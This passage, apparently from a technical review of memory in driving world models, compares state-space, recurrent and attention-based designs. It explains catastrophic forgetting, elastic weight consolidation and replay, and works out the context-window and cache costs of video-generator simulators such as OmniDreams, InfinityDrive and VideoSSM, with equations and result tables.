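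The researchers made Mamba's state four times larger to test whether it needed more capacity. Image quality got worse at 10 and 50 steps and slightly better at 20. This comparison is rough because the scores listed for the smaller state match the first version of the study, not the three-run averages. The matrix LSTM also had a separate memory of 8,192 numbers for each patch, and the study specifies no such arrangement for Mamba. Some of the matrix LSTM's advantage may come from these separate memories, as it did for Po and colleagues' block-wise model.

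Other evidence partly supports them. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) measured how many items different networks could recall with at least 99% accuracy. A transformer recalled all 10 items in the test. Gated linear attention, which has a matrix memory with a forget gate much like the matrix LSTM's, recalled 9. A linear transformer, whose matrix memory has no such gate, recalled 3. Mamba recalled only 1, even with a state four times larger. This suggests both the matrix and the gate matter when a network has to look things up.

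A model with a diagonal state can still have long memory in a maze. Recall to Imagine has a diagonal state and did well in the Memory Maze. Samsami and colleagues also tried the more complex matrix that S4 uses, and the agent performed about equally well. The matrices that write to and read from the state mix the channels in Recall to Imagine's layers and in S5, but not in Mamba's recurrence.

### Image quality can hide memory

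In *Echo-Memory*, King, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on a modern video generator. They attached different kinds of memory to the same network and kept the data, training and camera controls the same. In the main test, the camera turns 45° away from a distinctive object and then turns back. An AI model scores, from 0 to 100, whether the same object and scene have returned. A separate replay test follows a recorded camera path and scores the frames by PSNR.

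| Memory | Return score | Replay PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 earlier frame | 12.25 | 10.03 |
| 5 earlier frames | 50.75 | 11.92 |
| 20 earlier frames | 58.63 | 12.54 |
| Light recurrent state-space memory | 34.75 | 12.69 |
| Block-wise state-space memory | 69.00 | 9.59 |

The block-wise memory had the best return score and the worst replay score in this group. If ranking memories by image quality can put them in the wrong order, the SSIM comparisons in Laird and Clark's study may understate what their state-space models retained. The gap between the two state-space designs also supports the view that how a model's state connects to the image matters more than whether the model has a state.

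A model that turned the camera too little during the return test would keep the object in view and score well without remembering anything. The block-wise model's low replay score could partly reflect poor camera control, which would not show up in the return score because that score compares the first image with the last ones. On a sample of cases, the AI judge's scores had a correlation of 0.96 with a person's, but both saw the same images, so their agreement does not rule out this problem.

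### What each design costs

Samsami and colleagues compared how computation grows with the length of the past, L, and the number of imagined steps, H. The entries leave out constant factors.

| Design | One training pass | Each step while acting | Each imagined step | Parallel training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | L² | L² | (L + H)² | Yes |
| Recurrent network | L | 1 | 1 | No |
| State-space model, convolution | L | 1 | L | Yes |
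| State-space model, parallel scan | L | 1 | 1 | Yes |

For the 600 frames of a traffic light's cycle, L² is 360,000. The attention figures apply when the network recomputes everything at each step. If it stores earlier results, as Transformer-XL does within its cache, the computation for a new step grows roughly with L instead of L².

Constant factors can reverse the order. Deng and colleagues timed their models on one GPU, with training sequences of 1,000 frames. S4WM was the fastest to train, while the RSSM was by far the slowest but used the least memory. In imagination, the RSSM generated about 10 times as many frames per second as either of the other two models. Like the RSSM, S4WM does a fixed amount of work per imagined frame, but that work involves several layers with additional networks between them. Samsami and colleagues found that each imagined step was two to three times slower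 with S4's more complex state matrix than with a diagonal one.

Recall to Imagine was up to nine times faster than DreamerV3. In *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State-Space World Models*, a paper on agile quadrotor flight, state-space layers made world-model training up to 10 times faster and total training up to four times faster.

In Laird and Clark's study, the extra training time depended mostly on how the memory entered the transformer. Prepending the memory lengthened the sequence that attention had to process and raised training time by 164% to 238%. Adding the matrix LSTM's memory raised it by 75%, and adding the cache raised it by 2.5%.

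### From mazes to roads

A maze can test whether a network remembers an unchanging place that is out of view, as a driving simulator must when the car drives round the block. The key-and-door task also tests whether the network can update a stored fact by a known rule, as a simulator must for a traffic light.

Nothing in these mazes moves unless the agent acts, so they contain nothing like the hidden pedestrian. Deng and colleagues list their simple, predictable worlds as a limitation. Their error measure also depends on there being one right answer. If the pedestrian might come out at either end of the bus, a faint blur at both ends would have a lower average squared error than a sharp figure that is at the wrong end half the time, but a driving policy needs the sharp figure.

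The images are also only 64 × 64 pixels, even coarser than the ones MILE used when it kept running red lights. At this resolution, a distant traffic light may not be clear enough for a model to store its colour, even if the model can remember the colour of a maze wall for 500 steps.

The drive round the block takes 3,000 steps, which is also longer than any of Deng and colleagues' tests. Every model already struggled in Ten Rooms, where an episode lasts 2,001 steps.

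The largest difference may be in the training data. Each of the 28,000 maze training episodes shows the agent leaving a room and returning to it, so every episode rewards the network for remembering. Driving clips of 20 to 30 s contain few or no such returns.

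## What is catastrophic forgetting, and does it shorten rollouts?

If driving clips contain too few returns to the same street, engineers can train the model further on footage with more of them. This extra training can make the network worse at what it already does well, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. It is the second of the two problems that Guan and colleagues blamed for short memory in driving world models. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in 1989 in networks that learn one task after another, and called it catastrophic interference.

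### Two tasks that share a weight

Take a network with two weights that predicts whether the car ahead will stop:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The input x₁ is 1 when a red light shows ahead, and x₂ is 1 when there is a junction. An output of 1 means the car stops, and 0 means it keeps going. Task A consists of city clips in which the red light is a traffic signal at a junction, so both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 1. Gradient descent starts with both weights at zero, raises them equally and settles at w₁ = w₂ = 0.5.

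Task B consists of motorway clips in which the red lights are the tail lights of moving cars. In these clips x₁ is 1, x₂ is 0 and the right answer is 0. Only w₁ affects the output, so training lowers it to 0. The motorway prediction is then correct, but at the junction the network outputs 0.5 instead of 1.

The network could solve both tasks with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, and training on a mixture of the clips would have found those weights. Training on B alone did not reach them because it computed no error on A.

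The damage depends on how much the tasks overlap. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) measured this in language models that learned new facts. When those facts were about random identifiers, which had little in common with the names the model already stored, it forgot at most 4 percentage points of its old facts, even after learning a million new ones. The loss grew sharply when the new facts used meaningful names.

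### Elastic weight consolidation and replay

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, the paper that the survey cites, proposed a way to protect the old task without keeping its data. Once training on A has finished, the weights w* sit near a minimum of A's loss. Moving them by small amounts δ raises that loss by about

½ Σ_i Σ_j H_ij δ_i δ_j

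where H contains the second derivatives. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) keeps only the terms with i = j and adds them to the loss for the new task:

L(w) = L_B(w) + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (w_i − w*_i)²

L_B is the ordinary loss on task B. The second term pulls each weight back toward its value after task A, like a spring. F_i, the i-th diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, estimates how much A's loss depends on weight i and sets the stiffness of that weight's spring. The constant λ sets the importance of the old task relative to the new one.

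In the two-weight example, with half the squared error as the loss, F is 1 for both weights. At λ = 1, EWC moves w₁ to 0.25 and leaves w₂ at 0.5. The network then outputs 0.75 at the junction and 0.25 on the motorway, although other weights would solve both tasks exactly. EWC misses that solution because it uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which doesn't capture that raising w₂ can make up for lowering w₁. Larger networks usually have many weights that matter little to task A, and EWC lets those change freely.

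Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits. Each task shuffled the pixels of every image in its own fixed order. With plain gradient descent, accuracy on the first task started falling when training on the second began, and continued to fall. An equal penalty on all weights protected the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, the network learned new tasks and kept the old ones. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), under the same title, also found much less forgetting with EWC, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

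The harder test trained each agent on ten Atari games in sequence, with returns to earlier games. A game played at human level or better counted as 1, so the maximum score was 10. With plain gradient descent, the agent never learned more than one game and its total stayed below 1. With EWC, the agent learned several games but did not match ten separate networks trained on one game each. The EWC agent also had other help, including a module that recognised the current game and a few weights reserved for each game. Adding noise only to weights that were irrelevant according to F still lowered the score, so F underestimates the importance of some weights.

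The main alternative is replay, which mixes stored examples of the old task into the new training data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues accept that replay prevents forgetting but object that the store has to grow with the number of tasks. A world model can generate its own examples instead of storing them. *Continual Learning Using World Models for Pseudo-Rehearsal* (2019) explored this for simulated environments, and *Continual Visual Reinforcement Learning with A Life-Long World Model* (2023) also used it to train policies on earlier tasks. However, generated examples reproduce the old model's faults. If the old model never generates pedestrians coming out from behind a bus, the replayed clips won't show this either.

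### Why an ordinary rollout cannot cause it

Like the vanishing gradient, catastrophic forgetting belongs to training, because a simulator's weights w normally stay fixed during a rollout. At each step the simulator computes

s_{t+1} = f_w(s_t, a_t)

where a is the action and s is everything the model carries forward, whether a hidden state or the frames in a context window. If the pedestrian disappears from the simulation at step 120, the change must be in s. An engineer who restarts the simulator from the same frames, with the same actions and random numbers, gets the same video even after a thousand other rollouts. That would be impossible if the rollouts had altered the network's skills.

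Kirkpatrick and colleagues define catastrophic forgetting as a result of training on tasks in sequence, and none of their experiments measures how long a network retains a fact. Their Atari agent received only the four latest frames and had no hidden state, so it had almost no in-sequence memory to lose. The paper therefore only weakly supports the survey's claim about long-term memory.

Forgetting during training can still affect later rollouts. The model's ability to keep a gate closed while a bus fills the view is stored in its weights, and further training could overwrite it. The updated model would then tend to lose the pedestrian in every rollout, starting with the first. For driving, we need to know how often engineers train models in ways that could cause this, and whether anyone has measured the effect.

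### Adapting a general video model to driving

Many driving models start as general video generators. *DriveWAM* (2026), for example, retrains the whole video network of Wan2.2 on driving data, along with new modules for the car's actions.

Chang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Clearly, Forgetting Deeply*, measured what a model can lose in this kind of retraining. They compared Stable Video Diffusion, a general video generator, with Vista, a driving model made by training it further on driving footage. They also trained a third model from Stable Video Diffusion, using equal numbers of nuScenes driving clips and, as replay, clips of people cooking, playing sports and so on.

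One test used 200 difficult nuScenes clips, each 2.5 s long, that included red lights and turn-only signs. The models received no driving commands, and human reviewers judged whether the car in the generated video obeyed the traffic rule. A separate test measured whether road users stayed in the generated video for as long as in the real one.

| Model | FID | FVD | Correct stops at red lights | Road users that vanish too early |
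|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Video Diffusion | 20.7 | 128.4 | 30% | 11.0% |
| Vista | 6.9 | 89.4 | 12% | 14.3% |
| Trained with replay | 16.8 | 124.6 | 30% | 12.1% |

Vista's pictures were far better, but its car stopped at red lights less than half as often. Even the 30% rate is weak evidence that a model understands traffic lights, because in many of the correct stops other cars had already stopped ahead. All three models obeyed turn-only signs in just 5% of clips.

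Road users vanished too early more often in Vista's videos than in the general model's, but stayed too long less often, so the share with the right duration hardly changed (62.8%, compared with 63.5%). However, the accuracy of Vista's videos fell faster over the 25 frames. This is the most direct sign that further training can shorten the time for which a driving video generator stays accurate, but the 25 frames cover less than the 3 s for which our pedestrian is hidden. Chang and colleagues avoided longer rollouts because much of a street's future cannot be predicted from one view.

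The replay model may have kept the original's behaviour at red lights simply because training had changed it less. Its image scores were close to the original's, and no model was trained on the same nuScenes clips without replay, so the cause is unclear.

Chang and colleagues also describe the loss as different from ordinary catastrophic forgetting. In nuScenes, a road user moves only about 10% of the image's width in 2.5 s, and footage from a moving car is repetitive. A network can therefore reduce its training loss by drawing sharper roads and buildings without modelling how people and cars move. Similarly, Po and colleagues' video model ignored distant frames because recent ones were enough to lower its training loss.

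*The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) used a new set of 180,000 scenes to test vision-language models, which process images and text together, and found that they lost a significant part of their general knowledge after training on driving data. These models interpret scenes rather than simulate them, so the result shows that forgetting is a risk in driving but doesn't show how it affects rollouts.

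### Adding new data to a driving model

A company that expands to a new city or fits a new camera has to train its model on new images. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) studied a similar process in planners. They trained two working planners on seven groups of scenes, one group at a time, from nuPlan, a public set of real driving logs. They then tested the planners in 20 s closed-loop simulations. The table shows the driving score (higher is better) after all seven groups. The second training order is the reverse of the first.

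| Update method | PlanTF, first order | PlanTF, reversed | Diffusion Planner, first order | Diffusion Planner, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original planner) | 0.528 | 0.528 | 0.823 | 0.823 |
| Train all weights | 0.258 | 0.364 | 0.538 | 0.679 |
| Train small added modules only | 0.378 | 0.454 | 0.318 | 0.776 |
| Added modules with replay | 0.454 | 0.482 | 0.828 | 0.786 |

Freezing the original weights did not stop the planners from forgetting. In Diffusion Planner, the added modules amounted to 0.61% of the network's size, yet training them cut the score from 0.823 to 0.318. A replay store prevented the loss. It held 512 examples from each completed group, at most 3,072 in all, compared with 413,939 examples of new data.

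The order of the training groups mattered too. Without replay, Diffusion Planner's score was lowest after it trained on the last group, which came from scenes labelled as stationary. In the reversed order, that group came first, and later training probably repaired some of the damage.

Replay recovered only part of PlanTF's loss. The usual measure of forgetting compares the final score on each group with the score just after training on it. It did not show the loss because PlanTF was, on average, already worse than the original planner just after that training. Li and colleagues therefore compare every update with the planner it would replace.

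These planners receive lists of objects instead of images, and the groups are kinds of scene, not cities or cameras. The results apply to a simulator only by analogy, but they suggest that a company should keep some of its old footage and mix it into the training data for every update.

Training on short clips and then on longer ones is less risky, because a long clip still contains short-range events, such as a car passing behind a van, so the model keeps training on the earlier task. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) lengthens its training rollouts from 8 steps to 16 and then 32, and InfinityDrive, a driving video generator, also moves from short clips to long ones. The risk would be greater if the long clips came from a different source, such as motorway drives with no pedestrians. Engineers could then keep short city clips in the training mix, much as Fan and colleagues trained networks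 on short and long gaps together.

Reinforcement learning after pretraining offers less protection against forgetting, because it rewards only certain qualities of the output and may use a narrower set of clips. *WAM-Sim0.1* applies it to a driving simulator, using clips chosen for visible road users and strong motion. A long wait at a red light has little motion, so the selected clips could give the model no practice at the light's timing. Maciej Wołczyk and colleagues showed in other settings that reinforcement learning can overwrite pretrained skills when no stored data protects them.

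### Agents that keep learning

An agent that keeps learning in new environments faces catastrophic forgetting in its standard form. Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2022) tested this directly in world models in *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, training DreamerV2 on a series of small game worlds. In one experiment, the agent trained on four tasks for a million steps each, and its buffer held only its most recent million steps of experience. By the end of the second task, the buffer contained nothing from the first. The agent forgot some of its earliest skills.

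Their remedy was reservoir sampling. Once the buffer is full, the agent stores a new trajectory with probability n/t, where n is the number the buffer holds and t is the number seen so far. If it stores the new trajectory, it discards an old one at random. Every trajectory seen so far then has the same chance of being in the buffer. This greatly reduced forgetting, but it failed when the second task was six times as long as the first, because the second task's data filled most of the buffer. A penalty that pulled all the weights back towards their old values performed poorly.

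These scores measure the whole agent, so they don't show whether the world model or the policy forgot. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, tested the two separately in DreamerV3, on four small grid-world tasks with three training runs. The replay buffer kept all past experience. On one task, the agent's final score fell to 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 in the three runs, below the pass mark of 0.6. However, the world model still distinguished successful moments from unrewarded ones as well as it had just after learning the task. When Nijjer froze the world model and trained the policy to copy the best of its own imagined attempts, the policy recovered the skill in all three runs without new experience.

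After the agent learned a second task without replay, its score on the first fell from 0.96 to between 0 and 0.27. Nijjer found that the agent had completely lost its old representations.

Nijjer's tests covered rewards, value estimates and the ends of episodes, and the imagined rollouts lasted 15 steps. The tests don't show whether the world model could still draw the old rooms correctly after several hundred steps, which is closer to what a driving simulator needs, but they suggest that keeping old data protects much of what a world model has learned.

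### Memory in weights that change during a rollout

The frozen-weights argument fails for models that store the past in weights and update them as they run. In *Titans*, Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025) introduced a design in which only the weights of a small memory network M change while the model runs. Laird and Clark tested this design as one of their four memory stores. *TTT3R* (2025), which applies a similar idea to reconstructing 3D scenes, distinguishes these fast weights from the slow weights that change only in training.

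For each input x_t, fixed matrices produce a key k_t and a value v_t, as in the matrix LSTM. The memory should return the value when it receives the key, so its loss is

ℓ_t = ‖M_{t−1}(k_t) − v_t‖²

The model then updates the memory's weights in two steps:

S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ_t

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} + S_t

The gradient ∇ℓ_t is large when the input is unexpected, so the memory records surprising events most strongly. θ_t is the step size. The term η_t S_{t−1} carries over part of the previous update, so the frames just after a surprise are also recorded. α_t is a forget gate that shrinks all the old weights, so stored content fades with time much as it does in Mamba-2. The model computes θ_t, η_t and α_t from the input. To recall something, it passes a query through M without changing the weights. Laird and Clark's world model uses only the gradient step.

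This is gradient descent on a new example at every step, so new observations can overwrite old ones just as task B overwrote task A. Suppose that M is an empty matrix, the keys have length 1, α and η are 0, and θ is 0.5. One step then stores a value exactly. The simulator first records a street with key k₁ and value v₁, then another with key k₂ and value v₂. If c = k₁ · k₂ measures how much the keys overlap, looking up the first street now returns

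M k₁ = (1 − c²) v₁ + c v₂

With no overlap (c = 0), the first street comes back intact. At c = 0.1, the result is 0.99 v₁ + 0.1 v₂, which is nearly right. At c = 0.9, it is 0.19 v₁ + 0.9 v₂, so the simulator would show mostly the second street. Two rows of similar terraced houses could easily produce keys that overlap this much. At most d keys of length d can avoid overlapping one another, so on a long enough drive some streets' keys must overlap. A deeper memory network is less restricted than a single matrix, but its number of weights is still fixed.

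Generated frames pose a further risk. If a fault in the video makes the bus suddenly dissolve, that frame will be surprising, so the memory will record the fault strongly.

There is some evidence of this interference in practice. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) gave a small Titans memory 10 to 50 facts. The memory fitted all of them in training but recalled only 0–40% when it had to produce the answer itself. However, the test was small and the paper promotes a rival method. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that missing code and unclear design choices made the original Titans results hard to reproduce.

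This kind of forgetting differs little from the ordinary loss of a hidden state. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) treats recurrent networks as learners that train on each input as it arrives. For example, when the matrix LSTM adds v_t k_tᵀ to its memory, it takes a gradient step that increases the match between the stored content and v_t. Such a network loses the same information whether we call the matrix a state or a set of weights.

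Video researchers have begun to use this kind of memory for long rollouts. *World-T3* (2026) adds it to a video generator so that places look the same when the camera returns, with a fixed amount of computation for each new block of frames. *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026) protects its fast weights with a version of EWC. It treats each new chunk of input as a new task and, after the usual update, pulls the weights back towards an earlier anchor:

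M_{c+1} = M′_c − λ F_c ⊙ (M′_c − M*_c)

Here M′_c is the memory just after the update on chunk c, M*_c is the anchor and F_c measures the importance of each weight. In a driving simulator, a weak pull toward the anchor would let the second street overwrite the first. A strong pull would preserve the first street but limit how much the memory could record of the second, as the equal penalty limited new learning on the digit tasks.

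## How much of the past do the video generators in today's driving simulators see?

Most driving video generators keep their weights fixed as they run, and many have no hidden state either. They hold the last few frames in a context window and drop everything older. For example, the simulator in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (Basant, Kar and colleagues, 2026) uses at most 0.8 s of its own past when it generates a single camera's view.

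### How the network generates a chunk

An encoder first compresses the video in space and time. In OmniDreams, it turns four camera frames into one latent frame, a grid of tokens. The network generates video in chunks of two latent frames, or eight camera frames.

The network produces each chunk by diffusion. In training, engineers mix a clean latent x with random noise ε:

x_τ = (1 − τ) x + τ ε

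Here τ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The network learns to estimate ε − x, the direction from the clean latent to the noise. To generate video, it starts from pure noise and works back towards τ = 0. OmniDreams takes only two steps because its engineers trained it to match the output of a slower model. It receives a text description of the weather and light, and a drawing that shows the lanes and boxes around the road users. The simulator therefore has to set every vehicle's path for the whole chunk before the network can generate that chunk. A decoder then turns the latents into images, the driving policy responds to them, and the next chunk begins.

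An earlier driving model, *GAIA-1* (2023), converted images into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and predicted the next token, as a language model does. A video diffusion model then turned the predicted tokens into video.

In a transformer, a new chunk gets its information about earlier ones through attention. For each past token n, every layer computes a key k_n and a value v_n. A new token sends out a query q, and the weight it gives to token n is

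α_n = exp(q · k_n / √d) / Σ_m exp(q · k_m / √d)

where d is the length of a key. The keys and values of finished frames don't change, so the network stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again for every chunk. OmniDreams gives this cache a fixed number of slots. Whenever a new latent frame enters, the oldest one leaves.

### What happens to a frame that leaves the window

Without a limit, the network would draw latent frame i from the distribution p(x_i | x_1, ..., x_{i−1}). With a window of L frames, it draws from

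p(x_i | x_{i−L}, ..., x_{i−1})

Two rollouts with the same last L frames and the same simulator inputs therefore have the same possible futures. If a pedestrian walked behind the bus in only one of them, the network cannot distinguish the two once the last frame showing the pedestrian has left the window.

A recurrent state loses information gradually. If it keeps 95% of a stored value at each step, 28% remains after 25 steps and 26% after 26. A 25-frame window keeps each frame in full detail for 25 steps, then drops it entirely.

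Things that stay in view can last much longer because each new frame copies them from earlier frames. A red light can stay red for as long as the camera sees it. But if the red phase is longer than the window, every frame in the window soon looks the same, and the network cannot determine how long the light has been red.

With a rolling cache, information from frames that have been dropped can still reach a new frame by one indirect route. The network computed the keys and values of each cached frame while attending to the frames before it, some of which have since been dropped. Each layer can extend this reach by almost one window. With 30 layers and a window of six latent frames, information could come from as far back as 30 × 5 = 150 latent frames, which is 20 s at OmniDreams' 30 frames a second. Training does little to encourage the network to use this route. In the last training stage,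 Basant and colleagues block the gradient at the cached keys and values of earlier frames, so, as with truncated backpropagation, an error in a new frame cannot train the network to store useful information in an earlier one.

### Published window lengths

*InfinityDrive* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compares earlier driving models, most of which trained on clips of 6 to 32 frames. The comparison gives no training clip length for GAIA-1. Vista trained on clips of 25 frames, or 2.5 s, and made a 15 s video in six passes, each starting from the end of the previous clip. *Vista* (2024) reports limits in efficiency and in maintaining quality.

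Less is public about two of the largest recent simulators. GAIA-3, from the driving company Wayve, has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, according to Autonomous Vehicle International, but its size doesn't indicate how much past video it uses. Waymo (2026) adapted its World Model from Genie 3, Google's general world model. According to the news report *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars*, Genie 3 can remember details for several minutes, including how an object looked before the user turned away. It is unclear whether the driving version kept that ability. In *World Modeling for Physical AI*, the blogger kashyap7x notes that runtime details are unavailable for both GAIA-3 and Waymo's model.

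| Simulator | Frames | Frames a second | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA-1 (2023) | no figure in the comparison | 25 | unknown |
| Vista (2024) | 25 per clip | 10 | 2.5 |
| InfinityDrive (2024) | 128 per clip | 10 | 12.8 |
| HorizonDrive (2026) | 11 latent frames | not stated | unknown |
| OmniDreams, one camera (2026) | 24 | 30 | 0.8 |
| OmniDreams, four cameras (2026) | 32 | 30 | 1.07 |
| GAIA-3 (2025), Waymo World Model (2026) | runtime details unavailable | | |

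The figures for Vista and InfinityDrive are clip lengths, which include the frames being generated. Even so, OmniDreams covers less time than Vista did two years earlier. It has to generate 30 frames a second at 704 × 1280 pixels so that a policy can drive in the generated video, and Basant and colleagues describe its window size as a tradeoff between memory and speed.

OmniDreams can work with such a short window because other software stores much of the information about the scene. According to kashyap7x, the simulators from NVIDIA, Wayve and Waymo all use one component to lay out the traffic and its long-term behaviour, and a diffusion transformer to turn that layout into sensor data. In OmniDreams, the simulator keeps the pedestrian's track while the bus hides them, so the network doesn't have to store their position. It does have to retain what their coat looks like, but after 0.8 s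 it has no direct access to a frame that shows it.

Basant and colleagues tested four driving policies on 501 recorded scenes, running each for 20 s in OmniDreams and in a simulator that reconstructs the scene from the recording. Both simulators ranked the policies in the same order by collisions and departures from the road, so a window of about a second was enough for this comparison. But the test counted incidents only while the car was within 4 m of its recorded path, and 20 s is too short for a drive round the block, so the results don't show how OmniDreams would handle a return to a street it had generated earlier.

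### Why the window cannot simply grow

Suppose that the encoder and the network's input layer together shrink each side of a 704 × 1280 image 16-fold. A latent frame is then a grid of 44 × 80 = 3,520 tokens. At 10 frames a second, a minute of video has 600 frames. With four camera frames to each latent frame, that makes 150 latent frames and

150 × 3,520 = 528,000 tokens

for one camera. If every token attends to every other, each layer compares 528,000² ≈ 2.8 × 10¹¹ pairs. Letting tokens attend only to the past halves the number. Generating one more chunk of two latent frames takes 7,040 × 528,000 ≈ 3.7 billion pairs per layer, and the network repeats this at every denoising step.

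The cache needs two vectors per token in every layer, one key and one value:

cache size = tokens × layers × 2 × width × bytes per number

HorizonDrive is built on Wan 2.1, a general video generator whose smallest version has 30 layers and a width of 1,536. At two bytes per number, each token takes 184,320 bytes. The three driving cases need the following amounts of memory for one camera at 10 frames a second.

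| What the window has to cover | Tokens | Cache | Pairs per layer for each new chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian behind a bus (3 s) | 26,400 | 4.9 GB | 0.19 billion |
| Traffic light cycle (60 s) | 528,000 | 97 GB | 3.7 billion |
| Drive round the block (5 min) | 2,640,000 | 487 GB | 18.6 billion |

An NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory, which is enough for the pedestrian but not for the traffic light. At 30 frames a second every figure triples, and each extra camera adds the same amount again. OmniDreams' six latent frames come to 21,120 tokens, which would need 3.9 GB in a network of this size.

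Splitting the attention reduces the computation. He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Models as World Models*, describe networks in which a token attends first to its own frame and then to the same position in other frames. For T frames of S tokens each, this replaces (TS)² pairs with

T S² + S T²

For the minute of video above, that is about 1.9 billion pairs, 144 times fewer. But the layers that attend to past frames still need a key and a value for every past token, so their cache is no smaller. The split also works better for a still camera than a moving one, because after a second of driving the same position in the image shows a different part of the street.

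Training also restricts the window. *HorizonDrive* calls it impractical to extend the window of the teacher, the slower model that a fast generator learns to match, because attention soon exceeds memory limits. A longer cache at run time doesn't help if the network wasn't trained to use it. Basant and colleagues found that inconsistencies built up once the cache rolled past the length of video their first teacher had trained on, and that a teacher with a longer context reduced them.

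### Longer clips in InfinityDrive

Guo and colleagues lengthened the window by giving up either resolution or frames in each training clip. When they enlarged each side of the image by a factor α, they kept only one frame in every α². At α = 2, the image has four times as many pixels and a 128-frame clip shrinks to 32 frames, so the number of tokens stays the same. Each frame keeps its original position number, which indicates how much time has passed. The network learns detail from the large images and motion across the full 12.8 s from the small ones.

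The researchers trained on clips of 16 frames, then 32, 64 and 128, starting each stage from the weights of the one before. This made it easier to learn from long clips with the small batches that fit in memory. The curriculum accounted for most of the gain in their ablation test, which added the components one at a time.

| Training method | FID | FVD |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23.88 | 175.17 |
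| With the 16-to-128-frame curriculum | 17.51 | 117.31 |
| With mixed resolutions as well | 17.40 | 115.62 |
| With the weighted loss as well | 14.92 | 113.91 |

InfinityDrive, by Guo and colleagues, uses memory injection to carry the past into the next clip. The first M frames of a training clip stay free of noise, and the network learns to generate the rest. During a rollout, the last frames of one clip become the noise-free start of the next. Po and colleagues similarly left the early part of some maze clips free of noise, which taught their model to use distant frames. Guo and colleagues did not test memory injection separately.

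Their weighted loss may work against long memory. It multiplies the error on each frame by exp(−λT), where T is the frame's distance from the memory frames and λ sets the rate of decay. This is meant to keep the next few frames faithful to the past and leave later ones free to vary. Training therefore rewards the network least for recalling something late in the clip, when a pedestrian who disappeared behind the bus at the start would reappear.

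The model also carries over only part of each clip to the next. Guo and colleagues list a 2-minute rollout (1,200 frames) generated in 12 passes. Each pass must then add about 100 new frames, which leaves room for at most 28 memory frames, or 2.8 s. A pedestrian can be hidden for 3 s and reappear within one clip, but the model cannot retain a street from five minutes earlier.

At 100 frames, InfinityDrive had an FVD of 113.9, compared with 234.6 for Vista.

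### Keeping the first frame

An attention sink, a method from language models, is a set of early tokens that never leave the cache. Attention weights must add up to 1 even when no token is relevant to a query, and a model can come to rely on the first tokens to take that weight. If the cache drops them, the output can become unstable. OmniDreams keeps the tokens of the first camera frame, and Basant and colleagues list the sink among the reasons for its stability over long rollouts, but they did not measure the sink's effect separately. Even with the sink and the longer-context teacher, FVD rose from 95.5 in the first 5 s to 268.4 in the last 5 s of a 20 s rollout.

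*HorizonDrive* rejects sinks for driving because the car moves fast and the scene changes quickly. Ten seconds after the start, the first frame may show a street that the car has left. That frame could help if the car drives round the block and returns to exactly where the rollout began, but it shows only the view from there.

*VideoSSM* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports another disadvantage of sinks, seen in general video. Generators with sinks often repeated content or froze because the fixed tokens outweighed the changing recent ones. On 60 s videos, LongLive, which uses a sink, scored 37.5 out of 100 for the amount of motion, against 50.5 for the paper's own model.

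### Compressing the frames that leave

The model of Yu and colleagues stores a summary of the frames that leave the window. When tokens leave, the network averages their keys and values and adds the result to a matrix M. In simplified form, the update is

M_t = d_t M_{t−1} + (v_t − v̂_t) k_tᵀ

where k_t and v_t are the averaged key and value, v̂_t is the part of the value that the old matrix could already predict, and d_t is a decay factor between 0 and 1. The matrix therefore records only what is new, much as Titans records surprising inputs. The network reads M with a query, as in the matrix LSTM, and adds the result to the output of ordinary attention over the window. A learned gate keeps this contribution near zero at the start of a video, when little has left the window, and raises it later.

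This makes the generator partly recurrent. A frame is available in full while it is in the window. After it leaves, a state of fixed size keeps a blurred version that gradually fades. Each kind of memory makes up for a weakness in the other. Po and colleagues had added local attention to their own state-space model because Mamba could not retrieve precise local information, which harmed individual frames and short-term consistency.

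Yu and colleagues tested their model on 60 s videos made from text prompts. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Model | Subject stays consistent | Background stays consistent | Amount of motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self Forcing (rolling window) | 88.25 | 91.73 | 35.00 |
| LongLive (window and sink) | 91.09 | 93.23 | 37.50 |
| VideoSSM (window, sink and recurrent memory) | 92.51 | 93.95 | 50.50 |

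In a study with 40 participants, VideoSSM received 41.1% of first-place rankings and LongLive 39.6%, which is close to a tie. The researchers compared complete systems with different training, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the recurrent memory. The consistency scores also don't test whether the model can recall something that has gone out of view. For driving, an experiment in which the camera leaves a street and comes back is still missing.

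### Linear attention is a recurrence

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* changes the attention formula itself in most of the layers that look back in time. In ordinary attention, the exponential exp(q · k_n) ties each key to the query, so the network has to keep every key until the query arrives. Linear attention replaces the exponential with the plain product q · k_n, and the sum can then be rearranged:

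Σ_n (q · k_n) v_n = (Σ_n v_n k_nᵀ) q = S q

The matrix S doesn't depend on the query. The network can build it as frames arrive and then discard the frames:

S_c = S_{c−1} + Σ_n β_n v_n k_nᵀ

The sum runs over the tokens of chunk c, and β_n is a learned gate that sets how strongly to write each one. This is a recurrence with hidden state S. A second running sum, over the keys with negative entries set to zero, scales the result, and another gate controls the output. Xiaomi calls the design Gated Linear Attention.

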